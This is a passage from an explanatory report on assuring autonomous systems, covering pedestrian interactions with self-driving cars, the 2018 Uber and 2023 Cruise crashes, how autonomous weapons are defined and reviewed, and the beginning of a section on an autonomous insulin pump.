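Crash counts also leave out most of what happens between a self-driving car and the people around it. Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, has examined these interactions with several colleagues by closely analysing videos of traffic, much as Suchman did with her recordings of the photocopier. In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Eric Laurier (2017) used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car. They found that drivers communicate by how they move their cars, and that other people interpret an automated car's movements in the same way, whether or not its designers intended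 them to communicate anything.

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied yielding in videos of Waymo cars and of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a driver had to supervise. The cars sometimes did not give way when they should have, and sometimes did not go when someone gave way to them.

In one video Brown has described, a family is waiting to cross a residential street with no marked crossing. A self-driving car slows down as it approaches, and the adults wave it on. The car stops beside them anyway, for about 11 seconds. The family takes this as permission and starts to cross, but then the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the car calls out an apology and explains that it is self-driving.

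The car made two mistakes. It did not respond to the wave, and it moved after a long stop had suggested to the family that it was giving way. A human driver would probably have gone when the adults waved, or waved back and let them cross. *Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) identifies gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as the basic elements of such exchanges. Most of these are ordinary parts of driving, so a car is signalling even when its indicators are off. For example, slowing down early and gently can show a pedestrian that the driver is giving way well before the car has to stop. Braking hard at the last moment can be just as safe when measured by distance, but it leaves the pedestrian unsure whether the car will stop.

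Because the family jumped back, a mileage comparison records the encounter as a few metres driven without a crash, the same as a smooth encounter. Some of the collisions the car appears to have avoided may have been prevented by other people's quick reactions. Human drivers benefit from these reactions too, so this does not by itself make the Waymo comparison unfair, but crash counts don't show how much each side contributes to avoiding collisions. Those contributions could also change as automated cars become common and more often have to yield to each other.

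The count also omits delay and obstruction, though a car that blocks a fire engine for two minutes may do serious harm without hitting anything. Land Line reports that in July 2026 the US regulator raised concerns with developers about automated vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews.

Like Suchman's recordings, the videos are better for finding problems than for estimating how often they occur, since people upload the journeys they find interesting. The software has also changed since 2023. A company could count how often its cars remain stopped after someone has waved them on, or how often a pedestrian starts to cross and then retreats, and use the counts as safety performance indicators under UL 4600. People would first need to review a sample of its recordings, because software that failed to detect the family's wave on the road would probably fail to detect it in the log too.

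## The 2018 Uber crash as engineers and social scientists read it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car's sensors and cameras recorded in detail what the software and the operator did before the crash, which a count of crashes per mile leaves out.

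The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, used those recordings to reconstruct the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest public account.

### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg roughly 350 feet ahead.

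| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
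| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

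The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. An object newly classified as a bicycle therefore had no recorded sideways movement, and the software predicted that it would stay still or travel along its lane. The software also was not designed to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. Yet ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. ATG used motorised dummies to train its operators for this hazard.

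The software's braking rules then made the effects of a late detection worse. If avoiding a collision needed unusually hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second, because ATG was worried about false alarms. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, leaving the operator to respond to the emergency.

A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact.

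- At the software's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 19.3²/14, or 26.6 metres.
- At the 9.0 m/s² that police estimated the car could manage on that road, it needed 20.7 metres.

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate full braking could at least have made the impact much slower. The collision was unavoidable within the software's own limit, so the software did not brake hard. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. Within both limits, the car would still have hit at 30 mph or more.

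According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to clear the car's path. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace, so a small delay to the car might have prevented the collision.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham, a British research centre, a car with the system also avoided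 a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

The car was in motion on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back at the road one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

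### What the investigators and prosecutors concluded

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

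ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. Supervisors could have spotted phone use in recordings from the cars' cameras, but they rarely checked them. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

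About five months before the crash, ATG had also cut the crew of each car from two to one to run more cars. The second person's main job had been to record unusual events, but a second person could also have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put her phone away. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car. The NTSB noted that people get worse at detecting an automated system's failures as they become rarer, which agrees with Bainbridge's argument about monitoring.

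Arizona required neither a permit nor an application for tests with a person on board. In December 2016, its governor had welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads", according to a University of York course text on FutureLearn. He suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its rules for other companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it. It also asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate each assessment. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California. The safety standard UL 4600, then nearing approval, was aimed at finished vehicles and would not have provided full guidance for tests.

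In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled out of court with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of how to model responsibility for such systems. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

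### Missing and late commands

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in complex systems, including those that arise when nothing has broken. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that components can all work as intended and yet interact in ways that make the system unsafe. The Tempe crash fits this description because the driving software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

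An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action. The analyst then looks for its possible causes and writes a constraint to prevent it.

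*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) gives an example of an unsafe control action in a fully automated car, in which the driving software sends no valid path to the motion controller while the car is going too fast on a motorway. A lost connection could cause this by leaving the software with wrong data from a remote server. The resulting constraint is that correct data must reach the software without delay.

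Engineers normally use STPA before an accident. Applying it afterwards to the NTSB's facts, with the hazard defined as the car getting too close to a pedestrian, gives a table like this.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Does not brake while a pedestrian is crossing ahead | It discards her earlier positions and does not allow for crossing away from a crosswalk | Keep an object's history when its classification changes |
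| Driving software | Does not brake hard once a collision is likely | The one-second delay and the rule against braking only to soften a crash | Brake hard even if the crash is unavoidable |
| Driving software | Alerts the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact | The delay begins without an alert | Alert the operator as soon as an emergency begins |
| Volvo's braking system | Does not brake | ATG's software switches it off | Keep an independent braking system active |
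| Operator | Steers and brakes too late | She is looking at her phone | Detect a lapse in attention within seconds |
| ATG's managers | Do not correct phone use | They rarely check the recordings and have removed the second operator | Monitor operators routinely and restore the second one |
| Arizona | Sets no safety conditions for the test | It requires no application | Review a safety plan before testing begins |

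The operator appears in only one of the seven rows, and each row points to a possible remedy. ATG adopted several of these before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and worked with Volvo so both braking systems could run together. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

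Engineers using STPA also examine when a command is itself dangerous, which helps explain the braking delay, the rule that looks worst in hindsight. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash. ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking, but ATG had some reason to worry about it. ATG reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this was weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

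The results depend on how much of the system the analyst includes. A diagram of the car alone would omit the managers and the state, and even this table omits the city of Tempe. The central reservation had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, alongside signs telling people not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on. The table also gives little explanation of why ATG's managers accepted so many weak safeguards at once.

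### Five sources of risk

Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, used the crash to look for reasons of this kind. He collected 48 public documents, sorted their descriptions of what went wrong into categories, and compared the categories with existing theories of accidents. He arrived at 24 patterns of failure from five sources:

- structural, meaning how the parts of the system interact. For example, ATG could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, so programming errors could quickly become errors in traffic.
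- organisational, meaning how people arrange and supervise the work. Nobody had designed a way to tell the operator that the software had detected a hazard and was delaying its response.
- technological, meaning what the equipment can and cannot do. ATG relied on experimental software for all hazard detection, although a simpler system was available in the car.
- epistemic, meaning what people know about the system and how they learn more. Test cars reportedly produced near misses faster than staff could review them, and one incident in which a car drove onto the pavement went unexamined for days.
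- cultural, meaning shared values and assumptions. Managers reportedly put great weight on the number of miles driven autonomously, which favoured having one operator per car.

The sources also reinforce one another. ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced the braking delay because of false alarms. According to press reports cited by Macrae, ATG issued passenger comfort targets in November 2017, allowing no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and restricted emergency braking a few days later. If that is right, removing the delay from the software would not fully fix the problem, because the next comfort target could lead engineers to add something similar.

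Some remedies that follow from his framework are easy to miss in a table of commands. A company could stop measuring progress by mileage, limit its fleet to the number of cars whose near misses it can review, and let any employee halt testing. ATG adopted something like the last of these when it allowed all employees to request a suspension over a safety concern.

Some of Macrae's evidence is weaker than the NTSB's data from the car. Of his 48 documents, 23 are press reports, many based on accounts from people inside the company, and these reports supply much of the evidence for the epistemic and cultural sources of risk. He calls the framework provisional because it comes from one crash. Without a comparison company, the study cannot show which of the 24 patterns mattered most, or how many are also common at firms whose cars have not killed anyone. The framework would also give a programmer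 little help in choosing a braking limit.

### Blame and the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the human operator. The idea is compatible with distributed agency, but it concerns how one person gets the blame afterwards for an action that many people and machines produced.

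Elish told MIT Technology Review that people need to ask who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments. The magazine notes that safety drivers often have little influence over the design of the systems they supervise. Elish wants regulators to consider whether a system's design makes its operator likely to succeed or fail, and how to distribute liability fairly.

The legal outcome fits her account. The operator was the only person to receive a criminal sentence, although ATG's managers had decided that she would work alone and that she, rather than the car, would handle emergencies. The operator could not have changed the braking rules or switched Volvo's system back on, and the software gave her 0.2 seconds' warning.

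The operator's own conduct fits less well with the idea that she took the blame for an impossible job. ATG banned phone use, Arizona prohibited drivers from watching video, and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but she streamed a television show anyway. On her previous pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. An operator who tried to keep watch but lost concentration after half an hour would be a much better example.

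The operator had almost no control over the design of the test, but in the last few seconds she had more control over the car than anyone else. It was therefore reasonable to blame her for failing to watch the road, but it would be a mistake to conclude that her failure alone explains the crash or that punishing her would prevent another one.

A more careful operator would probably have prevented this crash. But ATG's infrequent checks had already caught 18 operators using phones, so the company had good reason to expect that someone would be looking at a screen when the software failed. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion when it called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, though that phrase seems to understate her conduct, since she streamed a programme throughout the trip.

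Elish's reading supports remedies that engineers might leave out, such as making companies legally responsible for staffing, warnings and supervision. It does not help with the technical problem of tracking a pedestrian. Applied carelessly, it could also excuse any operator with a powerful employer. It focuses on the operator rather than Herzberg, who had no part in ATG's decision to experiment on a public road.

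### Cruise in San Francisco

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, examines the event in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

The pedestrian had been crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic when a human driver struck her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but could not avoid hitting her. The car then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her with it. Several sensors had indicated that she was underneath, but the software failed to recognise this.

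Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, the Cruise car had no operator on board, and its software braked hard when it faced a collision. California also required permits for testing and for driverless service, so the state was able to suspend Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

The two crashes are similar in other ways. In both, the car's sensors supplied relevant information that the software did not interpret correctly. Engineers had added the one-second delay in Tempe and the pull-over in San Francisco to make driving safer, but each did harm in a situation its designers had not planned for properly. Neither car's software gave its human backup enough notice. The Tempe operator could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Cruise had a remote assistance team, but the car started its manoeuvre almost instantly, before the team could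 assess the situation.

An STPA analyst could have written the unsafe control action in advance as "the car pulls over while a person is underneath it", but only by continuing the analysis past the first impact. An analyst who listed only "the car hits a pedestrian" as a loss might have treated the collision as the end of the event and the pull-over as part of the safe response.

Unlike the Uber car, the Cruise car had nobody in the driver's seat, so there was no obvious person to take the blame as a moral crumple zone. Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce. These consequences don't simply show a more accurate judgement about who had controlled the car, because they also came partly from the company's failure to volunteer that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

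That omission is a separate safety problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that discusses both crashes, counts Cruise's disclosure process among the failures and argues that trustworthy driving depends on how a company handles incidents and preserves its records. ATG gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, so outsiders can follow the Tempe crash at intervals of a tenth of a second. A regulator told only about the first impact in San Francisco would have known that another driver caused it and that the Cruise car braked hard. That regulator might have had no reason to question the manoeuvre that followed.

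## How autonomous weapons are defined and reviewed

Unlike a self-driving car, an autonomous weapon may kill people while working exactly as its designers intended, so assurance has to cover what it attacks, where and when, as well as whether it breaks down. The weapon need not look like a robot or use AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have used some of these weapons for decades without agreeing on which ones are autonomous.

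### Three definitions

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2017, used a much stricter definition. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. Systems that only followed preset rules in response to their sensors counted as automated.

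In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as a shape or heat signature.

The US and Red Cross definitions both depend on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets itself, and a weapon can meet either definition even if a person switches it on. Because the US definition uses the word "can", it includes weapons that have these abilities even if nobody uses them. The British definition depends on "understanding", which is much harder to test. An inspector can find out whether a missile needs a person's approval before it strikes, but would struggle to show that it understands a commander's intent.

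Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the US removed "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 directive. The change made little difference because the new version still defines an operator as a person.

### A battery, a drone and a mine

Consider three weapons:

- a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode, which classifies aircraft and missiles and fires at those it identifies as threats unless an operator stops it;
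- Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them;
- a naval mine that lies on the seabed and explodes when it detects the sound and magnetic field of a ship.

| Weapon | US directive | UK doctrine of 2017 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Automated | Autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
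| Naval mine | Outside the directive, though the wording seems to fit | Automated | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way |

The British column is the same for all three weapons because they all follow preset rules. A ban on autonomous weapons based on this definition would have left all three legal. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 for differing from those of other governments, and another Lords committee reported in 2023 that the government had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon.

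The mine seems to meet the American definition, but the directive excludes mines by name. Harpy's classification depends on how precisely its operator chose the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive if its designers intend it to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who launches Harpy against any enemy radar in an area has therefore not selected its target.

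Harpy is also highly autonomous by both measures in *Autonomy*, a short guide for lawyers from the University of Queensland, because nobody has to intervene after launch and its instructions cover a class of objects.

### Ability and permission

Many newer weapons are harder to classify because they can do more than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves while an operator supervises and can intervene. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision whether to attack. The company could apparently turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without changing its airframe.

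The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its most senior review only if their designers did not intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Intention matters here much as it does for SAE's driving levels. If only a software setting separates semi-autonomous from autonomous operation, an assessor needs to know who can change it. Commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would require the review.

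Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which mode a military used. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were acting autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Examining a drone could show its capabilities but not how its users had set it that day.

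Just Security also describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that then search for individual tanks are still attacking a group that a person selected. The directive requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that commanders intend, or to stop or ask for more input. But a wide area and a long time limit could leave the drones to decide which tanks belonged to the original formation.

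### The American review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three has to approve it again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they check that:

- the controls, training and military procedures let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
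- tests have covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- trained operators can understand its status and switch its functions on and off;
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use;
- lawyers have completed a review.

The required work includes verifying and validating hardware and software. After the first operational tests, engineers have to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They also have to test each new operating state, and may have to retest the whole system if a change affects how the weapon moves between states. Self-driving car companies also have to decide how much to retest when they update software.

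Weapons are harder to test than cars because an enemy can adapt to them. Suppose a weapon correctly ignores civilian lorries in 10,000 trials. This would be good evidence that it works in the conditions tested, but the enemy might then disguise missile launchers as lorries. If engineers adjusted the weapon to recognise the disguised launchers, it could attack real lorries. The directive therefore lists decoys, jamming and false signals as causes of failure. It sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its standard is "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks while the weapon still achieves its mission.

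The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves even more room for interpretation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", although officials often cite such a rule. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, target type and time limit before launch, and then let the weapon choose the specific target. According to Just Security, the US government said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Vague wording is reasonable in a policy that covers both ship defences and long-range drones, but each safety case then has to specify what the person must know and decide. Otherwise, nobody can test whether the standard has been met.

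Public statements make the Pentagon's position on human control less clear. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV, a Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The story also reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. A presidential memorandum that year ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

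Some of the most familiar autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised systems do not need it if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These answers suggest that some teams had not planned for monitoring, which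 the directive requires before fielding. They do not show that the military has fielded unsafe autonomous weapons, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

### Legal review and British assurance

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires parties to the protocol to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party, but the United States is not. US rules still require legal reviews, and the directive calls for a preliminary one before an autonomous weapon enters formal development.

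Lawyers have to consider whether soldiers can use the weapon while distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. With a rifle, much of this depends on the person firing it. With Harpy, lawyers need to know which signals it can distinguish and what happens if an enemy radar is next to a hospital, so they depend on the engineers' tests. Approval for use over open sea may not support use over a city.

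The Pentagon is trying to speed up some of this work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 order gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. The order also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing evidence is sensible as long as someone checks that the conditions are still the same.

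Britain's Royal Navy traditionally separates the safety of equipment from the training of its operators. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that this division fails when trained software makes judgements that a person used to make. They imagine an AI that seals a burning compartment and removes its oxygen to save the ship, killing the engineers inside. Certifying the valves and training the crew would not establish whether the software should have made that choice. They propose a third kind of assurance, "safe to operate itself safely", in which specialists would also examine the software's training data.

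Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the defence ministry and industry. They report that most participants confused automated capabilities with autonomy, despite detailed knowledge of systems such as Phalanx, a naval gun that can automatically shoot at incoming missiles. Their definition requires an autonomous weapon to be capable of learning, so a participant who called Phalanx autonomous would be wrong by that definition but right by the American one.

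The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules apply to AI throughout defence and are meant to put five ethical principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Teams must manage AI risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do. Because the rules concern AI, they could cover a program that recommends targets but leave out an older autonomous weapon that uses no AI.

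### What operators control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined how much control people have over air-defence weapons. They used public sources to catalogue automated and autonomous features in 28 systems from around the world, and studied several cases in which air defences had shot down the wrong aircraft. In one case, during the Iraq war in 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery's crew shot it down.

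Bode and Watts found that operators often kept formal control but had little ability to question the system's assessment. Operators might not understand how it classified targets, or might lack enough information about the situation or time to think. Their control could then amount to approving, or failing to veto, what the system had already worked out. Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" and argue that militaries have gradually made this limited role seem normal.

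Bode and Watts relied on public information and deliberately looked at accidents, so their evidence cannot show how often operators lose meaningful control. It does identify conditions that an assessor could test. For example, an assessor could run an exercise in which the system misclassifies a friendly aircraft, and measure how many crews stop the attack in time. Supervised air defence is also one of the categories that can avoid the American senior review, so having an operator may reduce scrutiny of the kind of system in which they found that operators' control could be weak.

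Trust affects whether an operator questions the machine. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people with experience of UK defence and security, including pilots, engineers and army officers, and found three ways of talking about trust:

- absolute trust, in which people hand over control without question, sometimes because a superior tells them to;
- interactional trust, which grows or shrinks with experience of the system;
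- self-based trust, in which people rely on their own ability to understand the system and take over.

More junior people, especially in land forces, tended to trust the systems absolutely, while pilots tended to want personal control. One interviewee who worked with underwater vehicles knew the vehicles had no intuition but still caught themselves treating them like sheepdogs. Another pointed out that a person can distrust a system while accepting that it is trustworthy.

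Ten interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are across the armed forces, and some people moved between them. The study is useful because the attitudes require different safeguards. A soldier who trusts a targeting system because an officer approved it may need practice in spotting its mistakes, while a pilot who distrusts it may need to see evidence of when it works. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard argue that proving a system technically reliable is not enough to earn trust. A crew's confidence in a Patriot battery is also no evidence that it identifies aircraft correctly.

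In *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman, who studied the photocopier users, and Jutta Weber argue that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and machines, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a weapon is by itself. It is more useful to ask whether the whole arrangement lets people act responsibly. For an air-defence battery, this means examining its radar, classification software, crew, training, rules for firing and the seconds available to decide.

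This fits Bode and Watts's findings better than a definition based on a button press, but it is harder to write into a treaty because the same battery could be acceptable with one crew and unacceptable with another. Lawyers could still turn parts of it into rules, such as a limit on the area a weapon may search or a minimum time for an operator to review a target.

### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. Definitions have been one of the obstacles. In 2018, China's definition of the weapons it wanted to ban would have covered very few, if any, because they had to be impossible to stop after launch and able to learn beyond human expectations, among other requirements.

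By November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The convention's review conference in Geneva that month gave the group two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. No treaty therefore defines an autonomous weapon yet, although the talks have focused on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

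States were divided at the conference in three main ways:

- Most supported a legally binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.
- Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed starting negotiations on one, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).
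- The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Because the convention works by consensus, a large majority could not outvote them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames the years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

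The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. This division makes its broad definition more practical, because a naval mine could count as autonomous without automatically being illegal. States could then debate where and for how long a navy may leave the mine active, instead of whether it understands a commander's intent.

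## Safety cases for autonomous technology in hospitals

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of these pumps to submit a safety case as part of the approval process, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). For an ordinary pump, much of the case concerns whether the machine delivers the drug at the rate a nurse entered. If the pump chooses the rate itself, its maker also has to show that the rate suits the patient.

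### An insulin pump that sets its own rate

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) describe a pump of this kind in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They developed it as a scenario with clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The pump represents future technology, so there are no results from real patients.

The patient in the scenario is 68, has type 2 diabetes and has developed sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, after pneumonia. The pump reads barcodes to check the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe of insulin. If they match, the pump selects its own limits and starts without further confirmation. A device in a large vein measures the patient's blood sugar continuously. Within its limits, the pump learns how much insulin this patient needs and changes the rate in advance.

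Sujan and colleagues adapted SAE's levels of driving automation to pumps and put this one at level 5, the highest. Current "smart" pumps, which check the identity of the drug and the patient, are at level 2. By SAE's own definitions, the new pump would be closer to level 3, because it asks a nurse to take over when it can't control the blood sugar. A hospital that took "level 5" in SAE's sense might wrongly conclude that no nurse needs to be ready. *optimising human and machine*, a University of York blog post about the project, similarly describes the "autonomous" pump on a busy ward as one actor in a connected system of people and machines.

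The choice of system boundary therefore matters as much here as it did for the post drone. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.1 Defining system scope* warns that assessors will not consider anything outside the boundary, and that others are responsible for it. If the boundary contains only the pump, assessors do not have to check whether a nurse is free to answer its alarm.

### Drawing the argument

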